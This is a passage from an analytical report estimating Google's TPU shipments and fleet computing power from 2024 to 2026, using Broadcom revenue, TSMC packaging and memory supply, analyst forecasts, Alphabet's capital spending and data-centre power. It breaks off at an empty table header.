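The v5p gives far less computing power for the money than either newer chip. It costs nearly 50% more than a v6e but runs at half the speed. Patel and colleagues attribute the v6e's higher speed to its larger grids of arithmetic units, which Google expanded from 128 by 128 to 256 by 256. If we use the lower of the v5p's two 8-bit speeds, the $12 billion buys even less computing power, under 0.5 million H100e. Google may still have had good reasons to buy the v5p, since some training jobs need its larger memory.

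The actual mix in 2025 was closest to the v6e row. In Epoch AI's January data, Google bought about 2.35 million TPUs from January to October for about $10.3 billion, or roughly $4,400 each.

The disagreement over the v7's price matters more from 2026, when the v7 makes up most of production. If each v7 costs $8,000 instead of $12,000, Google would get 50% more v7s for the same money, and 50% more computing power from them.

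### The count for early 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 441,000 TPUs in the first calendar quarter of 2026, with a 90% interval of 261,000 to 628,000, and that about 310,000 of them were v7s and 131,000 were v6e chips. It calculated these figures by applying its price and production mix model to the $5.46 billion of TPU revenue that it estimated for Broadcom's second fiscal quarter.

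The chip total was 44% lower than in the third quarter of 2025, although spending had risen. Computing power still grew slightly, from about 800,000 to 840,000 H100e, because the average chip was much more powerful.

A simpler calculation with the published medians gives a somewhat higher count. January fell in the previous fiscal quarter, when TPU revenue was about $4.7 billion if TPUs also made up 85% of XPU revenue then. One month at that rate and two at the next fiscal quarter's rate come to about $5.2 billion for the calendar quarter. With 70% v7s and 30% v6e chips, the average price is about $9,650, so $5.2 billion buys about 540,000 chips. Epoch AI's simulation must have used lower spending or higher prices than these medians, but 540,000 is well within its interval.

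The interval comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which shows how uncertainty in several inputs combines. The modeller gives each input a range of likely values instead of a single number. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this, usually thousands of times. The middle result becomes the estimate, and the middle 90% of results become the interval.

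Suppose one run draws $5.2 billion of spending, a 52% margin, manufacturing costs of $4,700 for a v7 and $1,650 for a v6e, and a mix of 70% v7s. The two chips then sell for about $9,800 and $3,400, and Google gets about 660,000 chips. Another run with the same spending but a 62% margin, costs of $5,300 and $1,800, and a mix of 80% v7s would give about 430,000 chips.

The next table shows how varying one input at a time changes the simpler calculation's result of 540,000 chips. The range for the production mix and the low value for TPUs' share of revenue are illustrative and don't come from Epoch AI.

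| Input | Range | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| v7 share of chips | 50% to 100% | 650,000 to 430,000 |
| Broadcom's margin | 50% to 65% | 630,000 to 440,000 |
| Cost of making a v7 | $4,600 to $5,500 | 580,000 to 500,000 |
| TPU share of XPU revenue | 85% to 70% | 540,000 to 440,000 |

The production mix and the margin have the largest effects on the estimated chip counts. Epoch AI's own intervals also suggest that the mix is a major source of uncertainty. Its 90% interval for the v6e runs from 29,000 to 229,000 chips, a factor of eight, while its v7 interval runs from 232,000 to 399,000. Epoch AI was evidently much less sure how quickly v6e production was ending than how many v7s Broadcom was making.

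The interval for the total is probably too wide. Its low end is the sum of the two chips' low ends (232,000 + 29,000 = 261,000), and its high end is the sum of their high ends (399,000 + 229,000 = 628,000). This assumes that both counts are very low or very high at the same time, but with fixed spending, more of one chip leaves less money for the other. If the two counts varied independently, the interval would be roughly 310,000 to 570,000.

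A simulation covers only the uncertainty the modeller puts into it. If Broadcom charges a much smaller markup on memory, every run uses too high a price for the v7.

### Later in 2026

Somala and You estimate in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (November 2026) that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs to all buyers in the third calendar quarter, about 65% more than in the second. The total computing power of the chips shipped doubled to 2 million H100e.

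These figures imply an average of about 2.5 H100e per chip, up from 2.1 in the second quarter and 1.9 in the first. A v7 counts as 2.3 H100e, so v6e production must have nearly ended by the third quarter. The small excess over 2.3 could be due to rounding or to the first 8i chips. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that production shipments of the 8i began in Broadcom's third fiscal quarter, which ended on 2 August.

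At $12,000 each, 800,000 chips would cost $9.6 billion. Broadcom's XPU revenue for the same three months was probably about $14.6 billion, if it met its forecast and the XPU share stayed at 73%. TPUs would then account for about two-thirds of XPU revenue. That is plausible now that OpenAI and others are buying XPUs, but well below the 85% that Epoch AI assumed for the spring. If TPUs still made up 85%, the average price would be about $15,500.

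Epoch AI's published price list stops at the v7, so estimates for late 2026 also need a price for the 8i. The 8i has 96 GB more memory than the v7. At $15 per gigabyte and a 57.5% margin, the extra memory would add about $3,400 to the price, bringing it to more than $15,000 if the other parts cost the same.

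## Checking the counts against packaging and memory supply

Chip counts based on Broadcom's revenue depend on prices that Google and Broadcom keep private. Packaging data allows a second estimate that doesn't require prices. All current TPUs go through TSMC's CoWoS packaging process, and banks and supply-chain analysts try to find out how much of its limited capacity each customer has booked.

### From wafers to chips

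In CoWoS, each chip's dies and memory sit on a layer of silicon called an interposer, which carries signals between them. TSMC makes many interposers on one wafer and later cuts it into separate packages. The number of chips is therefore:

chips = wafers × packages per wafer × yield

Epoch AI estimates the number of packages per wafer by laying out each chip's dies and memory stacks, allowing 11 by 11 millimetres per stack, and counting how many of the resulting interposers fit on a round wafer. Yield, the share of packages that work, is 95–99%, as in the cost estimate.

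For Ironwood, a bank forecast gives a usable figure. Deep News' *JPMorgan Raises TPU Forecast Again on CoWoS Capacity Support* (2026) reports that JPMorgan expected 3.7 million TPUs in 2026, mostly Ironwoods and eighth-generation chips, from 248,000 wafers (230,000 for Broadcom and 18,000 for MediaTek). That is about 14.9 working chips per wafer, or 15.4 packages at a 97% yield. An order of 10,000 wafers would then produce:

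10,000 × 15.4 × 0.97 ≈ 149,000 Ironwoods

The figure of 15.4 is approximate because the forecast mixes two generations. Some of Broadcom's wafers may also carry chips for its other customers, in which case each TPU wafer holds more than 15.

Running the formula backwards, from chips to wafers, tests a revenue-based count. Epoch AI's estimate of 310,000 Ironwoods for the first quarter of 2026 would have needed about 21,000 wafers. That is roughly a third of what TSMC could package in one month at the time, so packaging capacity doesn't make that count implausible.

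Older TPUs were much smaller, so more of them fit on a wafer. Epoch AI estimates that TPUs used 51,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024 and 81,000 in 2025. Dividing its chip counts by these figures, after allowing for the delay between packaging and sale, gives about 44 chips per wafer in 2024, when the v5e was the main product, and 30–34 in 2025, when Trillium was. The choice of generation can therefore change the estimated chip count by a factor of three, while raising the assumed yield from 95% to 99% changes it by only 4%.

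As with the revenue-based estimate, the mix of Trilliums and Ironwoods affects the estimate of computing power less than the estimate of chip numbers. A wafer of Ironwoods carries about 35 H100e. The average for the 2025 mix is also somewhere in the 30s per wafer, because a wafer holds over twice as many Trilliums as Ironwoods, but each Trillium has less than half the computing power of an Ironwood.

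### How much packaging and memory Google used

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI relies on analysts' figures for the end of each year. The table gives them in wafers per month.

| End of year | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000 | 16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000 | 75,000 |
| 2026 (expected) | 90,000 | 110,000 |

Assuming steady growth between these points, TSMC could package about 645,000 wafers in 2025. Other forecasts for the end of 2026 are higher. JPMorgan expected 115,000 wafers a month, and TrendForce cited a press report of 120,000–130,000.

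Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used about 87% of CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025, with Nvidia using 58.5% and the other three 28.5%. The next table shows each company's share of CoWoS capacity and of spending on HBM, with TrendForce's estimates for comparison. Amazon's packaging figures are what remains after subtracting the other companies' shares.

| Designer | CoWoS wafers, 2025 | Share of CoWoS | Share of HBM (Epoch AI) | Share of HBM (TrendForce) |
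|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 377,000 | 58.5% | 69% | 68% |
| Google | 81,000 | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| AMD | 55,000 | 8.6% | 7% | 10% |
| Amazon | about 47,000 | about 7% | 6% | 8% |

Google's share of memory is smaller than its share of packaging because most of its 2025 chips were Trilliums, which have 32 GB each, compared with 288 GB for Nvidia's B300.

Another, shorter Epoch AI analysis puts the four companies' share of CoWoS at over 90%, probably mainly because it uses a lower estimate of supply. It counts capacity from about eight weeks earlier, when TSMC had less, and arrives at 580,000–625,000 wafers. The roughly 560,000 wafers in the table are 87% of 645,000 but 93% of 600,000.

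These totals set only a loose upper limit on the number of TPUs. About 84,000 wafers of capacity in 2025 aren't attributed to any of the four companies in Epoch AI's accounts. Epoch AI says this remainder could be other designers' chips, idle capacity or errors in its own estimates. If Google had used all of it, there would have been about twice as many TPUs as Epoch AI estimates.

The four companies used 98–99% of CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Their share fell to 83–86% for the rest of 2025 as TSMC expanded capacity. Memory became scarcer over the same period, and by the last quarter of 2025 the four companies were buying 97% of the world's HBM.

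Memory spending is a poor way to count TPUs, but it does limit how many could have been Ironwoods. If Google's chips accounted for 9% of a $35 billion market, TrendForce's figure for their share, they used about $3.2 billion of HBM in 2025. At $15 per gigabyte, that would be enough for 6.6 million Trilliums or 1.1 million Ironwoods. Google clearly didn't get 6.6 million Trilliums, since they would have needed well over its estimated share of packaging, but we can rule out several million Ironwoods for 2025.

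### Which checks are independent

Epoch AI's 13% packaging share can't be used to confirm its chip counts. Epoch AI derived the counts from Broadcom's revenue and then calculated how many wafers they would need, so any error in the counts carries over to the share. The calculation can only show that the counts are impossible, if they would need more packaging than existed. For 2025 as a whole, the four companies' estimated use exceeded CoWoS supply in almost none of Epoch AI's simulations and HBM supply in about 5% of them.

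Estimates that start from wafer allocations are better evidence. Epoch AI compares its results with several:

- Global Semi Research estimated that Google needed about 80,000 wafers in 2025, almost the same as Epoch AI's 81,000.
- SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry website, put Google's share of 2025 demand at 13%, the same as Epoch AI.
- JPMorgan estimated that Broadcom used 96,000 wafers in 2025 and 70,000 in 2024, which are 19% and 37% above Epoch AI's figures for TPUs.

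The SemiWiki match is weaker evidence than it looks because Epoch AI takes some of its capacity figures from SemiWiki. Analysts also read one another's work, so these sources may not be fully independent.

JPMorgan's higher numbers cover all of Broadcom's packaging, which could include chips for Meta. This may explain the whole gap with Epoch AI's numbers in 2025, but the gap in 2024 is harder to dismiss. JPMorgan's estimates for Nvidia and AMD are within about 10% of Epoch AI's, so its numbers aren't much higher for every company. A separate forecast by GF Securities, a Chinese broker, also has more TPUs in 2024, with 2.76 million compared to about 2.2 million in Epoch AI's January data. Epoch AI may have undercounted TPUs that year.

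Amazon's Trainium2 chips are a rare case where outside estimates can be checked against a figure the company later disclosed. Epoch AI first estimated from evidence about Amazon's data centres that the company had 2.5 million of them. Amazon then said it had 1.4 million. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley had used CoWoS allocations to forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million that year, which Epoch AI considers quite consistent with Amazon's total. The forecast from packaging did better here than the estimate from data centres, though one result doesn't show that the method is reliable.

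### Forecasts for 2025 to 2028

Most outside estimates of TPU volume are forecasts by banks and research firms, usually based on wafer bookings and channel checks (interviews with suppliers). The table below gives them in millions of chips. Morgan Stanley's figures come from Fortune (2025), and GF Securities' come from Duprey's *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027* (2026). TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026) reports the forecast by Fubon, a Taiwanese financial group. The Wolfe Research and Mizuho figures come from 龙's *博通大跌之际，这家投行放出“大卫星”*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The last row is from DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026).

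| Forecaster | Published | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | December 2025 | – | – | 5 | 7 |
| JPMorgan | January 2026 | – | 3.7 | 5 | – |
| Wolfe Research | quoted June 2026 | – | – | – | 7 |
| Mizuho channel check | quoted June 2026 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 10.7 | 35 |
| Fubon | July 2026 | – | – | – | 12–15 (ninth generation only) |
| GF Securities | August 2026 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 8.8 | – |
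| DIGITIMES | October 2026 | – | 3.4 (implied) | 8.0 | – |

The two methods agree fairly well for 2025. Epoch AI counted about 2.35 million TPUs by early November, so its total for the year should be close to the outside estimate of 2.4–2.9 million.

Epoch AI's estimates and the forecasts disagree about 2026. Epoch AI's estimates for Broadcom add up to about 1.7 million TPUs in the first three quarters. Even the lowest forecast for the year, DIGITIMES's 3.4 million, would require another 1.7 million in the fourth quarter, twice as many as in the third. MediaTek's chips would close only a small part of this gap.

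The price of an Ironwood may explain some of the difference. JPMorgan's forecast includes about 3.4 million chips from Broadcom. At Epoch AI's median price of $12,000, they would cost about $41 billion, slightly more than Broadcom's projected XPU revenue from all customers in fiscal 2026. Calendar-year revenue should be several billion dollars higher, but it also includes chips for OpenAI, Meta and others. At $8,000 each, the lowest reported price, the same TPUs would cost $27 billion, so much more of the projected revenue could come from other customers.

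The lower price would also raise Epoch AI's count for the first three quarters to about 2.5 million, which would make 3.4 million for the year plausible. The packaging forecasts are therefore some evidence for a price below $12,000. However, Broadcom's guidance on profit margins is evidence against a price that low, and the forecasts may be too high.

Doubts about the 2026 forecasts go back to December 2025. Peddie's *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* noted that forecasts for the year had jumped from about 2 million TPUs to 4 million. A post by Dan Nystedt, republished by AI Gossip (2025), cited a media report that forecasts of 4 million were wrong because TSMC wouldn't add much CoWoS capacity until 2027. Fubon also expected fewer TPUs than most analysts did, according to Wccftech. Liu and Chen's *Google TPU demand remains strong, but CoWoS and memory cap 2026 production* named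 memory as a second limit. TrendForce's *Google Led TPU Innovation with Patent Spike* forecast growth of more than 40% in 2026. Growth of 40% from 2.4 million gives about 3.4 million, the same as DIGITIMES's implied figure.

TPU forecasts for 2027 have risen quickly. Morgan Stanley's forecast of 5 million was 67% above its previous estimate, which must have been about 3 million. Ten months later, DIGITIMES expected 8 million. TPU forecasts have risen partly because capacity forecasts keep rising. JPMorgan raised its CoWoS forecast twice in three months, and raised its TPU forecast with it.

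### Testing the forecast of 35 million

Wafer capacity is most useful for testing extreme forecasts, such as Mizuho's 35 million TPUs in 2028. Longport's *Morgan Stanley* reports an April 2026 forecast that TSMC's CoWoS capacity for all customers would reach 160,000–170,000 wafers a month by 2027, or about 2 million a year. JPMorgan's forecast for 2027 (5 million TPUs from 405,000 wafers) implies about 12.3 chips per wafer, fewer than in 2026, presumably because the packages are getting larger. The next table shows how many wafers each 2028 forecast would require at that rate.

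| TPUs in 2028 | Wafers needed | Share of TSMC's 2027 capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million (Morgan Stanley, Wolfe) | 0.57 million | 29% |
| 15 million (Fubon, high end) | 1.2 million | 61% |
| 35 million (Mizuho channel check) | 2.8 million | 143% |

Packaging Mizuho's 35 million TPUs would take more than all the capacity TSMC is expected to have in 2027, and TrendForce says Nvidia has booked over half of TSMC's capacity. JPMorgan forecasts that Google's chips will use roughly a quarter of it in 2026. At that share, TSMC would need nearly six times its expected 2027 capacity to package 35 million TPUs. TSMC will probably expand further in 2028, and other companies will package some TPUs, but neither is likely to close a gap this large.

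Comparisons with the rest of the industry lead to the same conclusion. DIGITIMES expects the whole industry, including Nvidia, to ship about 26 million high-end AI chips for data centres in 2027. Counterpoint Research forecasts about 15 million custom AI chips from all the large cloud companies in 2028. It also says that nearly 5 million MediaTek-partnered TPUs would be about 26% of that year's custom chips, which implies a total closer to 19 million. Mizuho's model had predicted only about 7 million.

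According to 龙, one market commentator accepted that Mizuho's arithmetic was consistent but argued that no supply chain could grow by 185% a year. It is unclear where Mizuho's figure of 35 million comes from. One speculative explanation is that it counts compute dies rather than chips. Fubon expects the ninth-generation TPU to contain four compute dies, so 35 million dies would make about 9 million chips, which is much closer to the other forecasts.

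Fubon's forecast of 15 million TPUs is feasible only if TSMC has help with packaging. It would need most of TSMC's 2027 packaging capacity, and more if a chip with four compute dies takes up more of each wafer. Fubon's analysts suggest that TSMC alone may not be able to meet Google's demand and that Intel could package some of the chips. The forecasts of 7 million fit easily within TSMC's expected capacity.

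### Errors in the packaging route

Epoch AI assumes that a chip enters CoWoS packaging about eight weeks before it ships, with a range of six to ten weeks, and that TSMC finishes its processor die about ten weeks before. It therefore counts two-thirds of the chips shipped each quarter as packaged in the previous quarter. Of the 441,000 TPUs that Broadcom shipped in early 2026, for example, it counts about 294,000 as packaged in late 2025. If production grows 134% a year, as DIGITIMES expects for 2027, about 14% more chips are packaged in a calendar year than are shipped. Counting packaged chips as shipped would overstate the fleet by that much, even before allowing for the time Google takes to install them.

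Chips and memory in storage cause a related problem. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's and AMD's balance sheets to estimate how many unfinished or unsold chips the companies hold. It can't do this for Google, whose suppliers hold the parts, so it probably understates how much packaging and memory TPUs used.

Customers also change their bookings. In December 2025, TrendForce cited a Taiwanese newspaper report that MediaTek had doubled its 2026 allocation for Google's chips from 10,000 wafers to 20,000 and might negotiate for over 150,000 in 2027. A month later, JPMorgan expected 18,000 wafers in 2026 and 55,000 in 2027. At 12.3 chips per wafer, the two 2027 figures differ by almost 1.2 million TPUs. A booking also doesn't show which chip the wafers will be used for, since Broadcom could move them from a TPU to another customer's design.

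A count based on TSMC's wafers misses chips that other companies package. This matters little for 2026, because the packaging firms Amkor and ASE were still qualifying to package TPUs and JPMorgan expected no significant volume from them that year. The omission could be large by 2028. Tom's Hardware reports that Google has booked Intel to package more than 3 million TPUs, which would be over 40% of a 7 million total.

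Intel's process, called EMIB, connects dies through small silicon bridges instead of a full interposer, so the number of CoWoS packages per wafer doesn't apply to it. The yield may also differ. Kuo (2026), in *Ming-Chi Kuo on Intel's EMIB-T packaging for Google TPU v8e (Humufish)*, reported a 90% yield for the version Google plans to use, but that figure came from validation tests of a process still in development. TechSpot notes that chips designed for EMIB aren't directly compatible with the newer form of CoWoS, so Google couldn't easily switch orders between Intel and TSMC if one fell behind.

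Google could have CoWoS packaging capacity it can't fill if other supplies run short. DIGITIMES expects the main shortages in 2027 to move to HBM, circuit boards and the materials used in the base of each package. SemiAnalysis projects that AI chips will take 86% of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers that year, and Ironwood's dies are made on the same process.

News reports often repeat forecasts as if they were facts. TechSpot wrote in July 2026 that Nvidia "supplied" 8.2 million data-centre chips in 2026, with five months of the year left. Its headline also presents Fubon's forecast as Google's own plan. Once the year is over, such forecasts are hard to tell from counts of chips delivered. Anyone using the 4.3 million figure for 2026 should therefore check whether an analyst has updated it since June.

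## What Google's statements and data centres show

The estimates so far come mostly from Google's suppliers. Google itself has disclosed cluster sizes, capital spending and some facts about its data centres. These disclosures can give a minimum and maximum size for the fleet, but the range is wide.

### Pods and training runs

Google's dedicated network can link up to 9,216 Ironwood chips in one pod, but the size of a pod doesn't show how many pods Google owns. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 310,000 Ironwoods in early 2026, enough to fill about 34 pods of that size. Nothing Google has published confirms or rules out that number of pods.

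A named training run is better evidence because the chips it used must have existed. Google has said that it trained Gemini 2.5 on multiple v5p pods of 8,960 chips each, in more than one data centre. "Multiple" means at least two, so Google had at least 17,920 v5p chips. Epoch AI's counts add up to about 650,000 v5p chips from the start of 2024 to mid-2025. The minimum is less than 3% of that total, so it can rule out only very low estimates.

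Google hasn't given a chip count for its newest training run. In Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), chief executive Sundar Pichai described the first stage of training for Gemini 4 as the company's most ambitious yet. That suggests a larger cluster than before, but he could also have meant a longer run.

The largest number Google has mentioned is a million chips. *Google scales TPU systems to 1 million chips* (Lin, 2026) describes a Google presentation in September 2026 at SEMICON Taiwan, a chip-industry trade show. Google explained how it links TPUs into clusters, then clusters across a data centre, then several data centres, with power becoming the bottleneck as the system grows. Like a pod size, the figure shows how many chips Google can connect, but not that it has run one job on that many.

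A system that large is at least plausible, since Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 1.7 million TPUs to all buyers in the first three quarters of 2026. A million Ironwoods would equal 2.3 million H100e, more than half the TPU computing power that Google owned at the end of 2025. If Google confirmed using a million at once, that would give a far more useful lower bound on the size of its fleet than Gemini 2.5 does.

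Plans are weaker evidence than either. Pichai (2025) told investors that Anthropic planned to use up to a million TPUs, but that was an upper limit on future access, and most of those chips had probably not been made yet.

### Short supply and old chips

Google's executives have repeatedly said the company doesn't have enough computing power. In February, on the *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) of Google's parent company, Alphabet, Pichai said he expected supply to stay short all year. On the *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), he said Cloud revenue would have been higher if Google had been able to meet demand. By July, Google was supplementing its own data centres with more expensive capacity from other cloud companies, according to S&P Global (2026).

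A shortage depends on demand as well as supply, so these remarks are consistent with a fleet of either 3 million or 6 million H100e. They suggest that few working chips are idle for lack of customers. But chips may also be idle because they lack a building or a grid connection, and in Alphabet's February transcript Pichai lists power and land among the constraints. Google could therefore own a much larger fleet than it is running, even while it is short of computing power.

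Google has also said that TPUs seven and eight years old are still fully used, which is a reason not to subtract chips from the fleet after a standard lifetime, such as five years. Counting these old chips has little effect on total computing power because they are slower than a v4. Even a million of them would add less than 0.14 million H100e.

Gemini usage figures can't be converted to chip counts either. Customers' direct use of Google's models grew 60% in one quarter, from 10 billion tokens (short pieces of text) per minute in late 2025 to 16 billion in early 2026, but this doesn't show that the fleet grew by 60%. Google cut the cost of serving each unit of Gemini output by 78% during 2025, partly by improving the models and keeping its hardware busier. If hardware needs fell as much as cost did, the same chips could produce about 4.5 times as much output at the end of the year as at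 the start.

### Capital spending as a ceiling

Alphabet's capital expenditure includes what Google pays for the TPUs it keeps, so it sets a maximum on that spending. The company spent $52.5 billion in 2024, according to Reuters' *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (2025), and $91.4 billion in 2025. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports $51.4 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That brought the total for the first nine months to $132 billion, and Alphabet planned to spend $195–205 billion for the full year.

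Most of this money doesn't buy TPUs. About 60% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers, and the other 40% on data centres and networking equipment. The servers include Nvidia machines and the ordinary ones that run Search, YouTube and most of Google Cloud. The table below gives a rough breakdown for 2025. It treats all capital spending as technical infrastructure, which Alphabet says makes up the vast majority of it.

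| Item, 2025 | Spending ($bn) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and networking | about 37 | 40% |
| TPU chips | 12–13 | 13–14% |
| Nvidia equipment | about 18 | 20% |
| Other servers, and the rest of each TPU server | about 24 | 26% |

The TPU figure comes from Epoch AI. The Nvidia figure of $18 billion is based on Epoch AI's estimate that Google accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which totalled roughly $200 billion. Some of the $18 billion paid for networking, so that part belongs in the first row, and the last row should be somewhat larger.

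TPUs supply about three-quarters of Google's computing power, but Google probably spent more on Nvidia equipment than on TPU chips, mostly because Nvidia's prices are higher. By August 2024 it had ordered 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, worth about $15 billion, though buyers cancelled or delayed some such orders when the racks overheated. One industry analyst quoted by Epoch AI claimed that a shortage of TPUs had forced Google to buy large numbers of Nvidia chips. If so, a rise in Google's capital spending could mean that it was getting fewer TPUs than it wanted.

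If Google had spent its whole 2025 server budget of about $55 billion on TPUs, it would have bought 12.5 million at that year's average price of roughly $4,400. This upper limit is more than four times the outside estimates of 2.4–2.9 million for 2025, so it doesn't help choose between them.

The totals can also change for reasons unrelated to computing. In April, Alphabet raised its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion to cover investment related to its purchase of Intersect, an energy and data-centre developer. Converting that increase into Ironwood chips at $12,000 each would wrongly add more than 400,000 chips to an estimate of Google's fleet. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, warned in February that component prices and the timing of payments affect the reported figure.

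Capital spending is more useful as a check on growth. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, TPU chips made up 13–14% of Google's capital spending in both 2024 and 2025. The same share of the 2026 plan would be $25–29 billion, which fits the $20–30 billion implied by Broadcom's revenue if Google accounts for between half and three-quarters of that revenue. This is only weak support, because Epoch AI's 2025 figure is partly based on the growth in capital spending.

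The check is also becoming harder to use because Google now buys TPUs to resell, and companies normally record goods for sale as inventory, not capital expenditure. Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026. Rijo notes that Alphabet doesn't explain the rise, but complete TPU systems are the likely explanation, since their sales contributed meaningfully to Cloud's growth that quarter. If the whole $10.9 billion increase were Ironwoods at $12,000 each, that would be about 900,000 chips. The true number must be lower, because the inventory also includes the rest of each system and Google's phones.

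Revenue from these sales won't give a chip count directly either, because the price also covers networking, storage and software. In *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026), Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, says customers are buying "much more than just a chip".

### From megawatts to chips

Electricity offers a route that needs neither prices nor supplier accounts. A data centre can run only as many chips as its power supply allows:

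chips = site power ÷ overhead ratio ÷ IT power per chip

The overhead ratio is the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. The remaining power goes mainly to cooling and electrical losses. Google reports an average ratio of about 1.09 across its data centres, which is low for the industry. The IT power per chip should include each chip's share of the power used by host processors and network switches, since they draw from the same supply.

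When Google launched Ironwood, it said that a full pod of 9,216 chips draws nearly 10 megawatts, which works out to about 1.08 kilowatts per chip. It didn't specify which supporting equipment that includes, so a working installation could draw more per chip.

In October 2025, Google announced a campus in Visakhapatnam, India, with a planned capacity of about a gigawatt. Dividing 1,000 megawatts by 1.09 leaves 917 megawatts for computing, enough to run about 850,000 Ironwoods at 1.08 kilowatts each, or 2 million H100e. The completed campus could therefore power about half as much computing as all of Google's TPUs provided at the end of 2025.

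This is the most the site could run if it contained only Ironwoods. The next table shows how the result changes under other, illustrative assumptions.

| Assumption | Ironwoods |
|---|---|
| All computing power goes to Ironwoods | 850,000 |
| The gigawatt excludes cooling and other overhead | 930,000 |
| Each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts | 655,000 |
| Half the power goes to other equipment | 425,000 |

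The last row matters most, and outsiders know the least about it. Google could fill the campus with TPUs, Nvidia chips, ordinary servers or any mixture. It will also build the site over several years, and will probably be installing later generations of chips by the end. *Google outlines AI compute expansion, speeds TPU cycle to 6 months* (Lin, 2026) reports that new TPUs now arrive about every half-year, so even a correct list of the chips in one building would soon be out of date for the next.

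Analysts can estimate the capacity of an operating site from satellite images, for instance by counting the cooling units on its roofs. Epoch AI is generally 80% confident that its site estimates are within a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If satellite images were the only evidence for a gigawatt site, an estimate of 850,000 Ironwoods would have a range of roughly 570,000 to 1.3 million, not counting uncertainty about what hardware was inside.

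Estimating the whole fleet this way would require repeating the calculation for every Google site with TPUs. Google builds most of its data centres but leases others, where it may share a building with other companies. Surveys of AI data centres mostly cover the largest new campuses, so they miss chips in older and smaller buildings. Missing sites lower the estimate and counting ordinary servers as TPUs raises it, but there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

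Epoch AI does use site capacity to estimate the chips owned by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI has concentrated its computing in a few very large sites filled with Nvidia chips, so missing information is much less of a problem than it is for Google.

### How Amazon corrected an estimate

Estimates based on data centres can be far off, as happened with Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5 million in January 2026 was about 1.8 times the figure Amazon gave a month later, when it said 1.4 million had "landed". The excess equals more than 0.7 million H100e, since a Trainium2 has about two-thirds of an H100's speed.

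The estimate started from two campuses that Amazon had built for Anthropic. In the version that Epoch AI later published, a site in Indiana held about 714,000 chips at the end of 2025 and one in Mississippi about 320,000, for a total of just over a million. Epoch AI then assumed that the two sites held 70–85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips, and that Anthropic used 60–90% of all Trainium2 chips. With the midpoints of both ranges, the calculation is:

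1.03 million ÷ 0.775 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.8 million

Epoch AI's simulation gives a median of 1.9 million and a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million, which only just includes Amazon's figure. If the counts for the two sites were right, those sites held about 74% of all Trainium2 chips, compared with the 58% implied by the midpoints. The largest error may therefore have come from scaling up from the known sites to the rest of the fleet. Epoch AI may also have overestimated the number of chips at the two sites, and Amazon's total isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

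The same method would probably work less well for Google. Amazon's two sites held most of the chips in question, and Amazon had confirmed nearly 500,000 at the Indiana site by October 2025. Google has more sites and a wider mix of equipment, and it has not confirmed a comparable figure for any site.

Estimates based on revenue have been more accurate, though again in only a few cases. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million newer Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's revenue model gave 4.3 million Hoppers, which was 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, which was 15% too low. The test was not fully independent, because Epoch AI took Huang's figures into account when it set its Hopper prices.

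The TPU estimate uses a similar method, but its revenue and price figures are less certain. Its 90% interval for Google's TPUs at the end of 2025, 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e, allows for an error of only about 20% in either direction. That seems a little narrow given the Nvidia result. An error as large as the one for Trainium2 is less likely, because the TPU estimate doesn't extrapolate from a few buildings.

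A statement from Google like Amazon's would settle much of the uncertainty if it named the chip. For example, Google could disclose how many Ironwoods Broadcom delivered to all buyers in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates 310,000 at a median price of $12,000, but the same money would have bought 465,000 at $8,000. A disclosed figure near either number would largely resolve the dispute over price, and analysts could apply the answer to every later quarter in which Ironwood was the main product.

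A total for all TPU generations would be much less informative, because their speeds differ so much. Google would also need to say whether the number included chips it had sold, and whether it counted chips on delivery or once they were running. Even Amazon left the second point unclear, since "landed" could mean either. Its figure also appeared to describe early February, not the end of December. Epoch AI suggests allowing about 10% for these ambiguities, far less than the 44% by which Amazon's statement cut the earlier estimate.

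## From chips to computing power: the fleet from 2022 to 2026

Estimating the computing power of Google's running TPU fleet from quarterly chip counts takes four steps. The analyst multiplies each generation's count by its H100e value, adds up the quarters, and subtracts both the chips Google has retired and those it has received but not yet switched on. Epoch AI does only the first two steps, so its published totals cover every TPU delivered since the data began and are larger than the running fleet.

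Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2025 Broadcom sold about 729,000 Trilliums, worth 0.93 H100e each, and 51,000 Ironwoods, worth 2.33 each. The Trilliums add up to 677,000 H100e and the Ironwoods to 119,000, for a total of about 796,000.

### The total by date

The table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, except for the end of 2025, where the H100e figure is Epoch AI's own published total.

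| Date | TPUs delivered so far (millions) | H100e (millions) | Range (millions of H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
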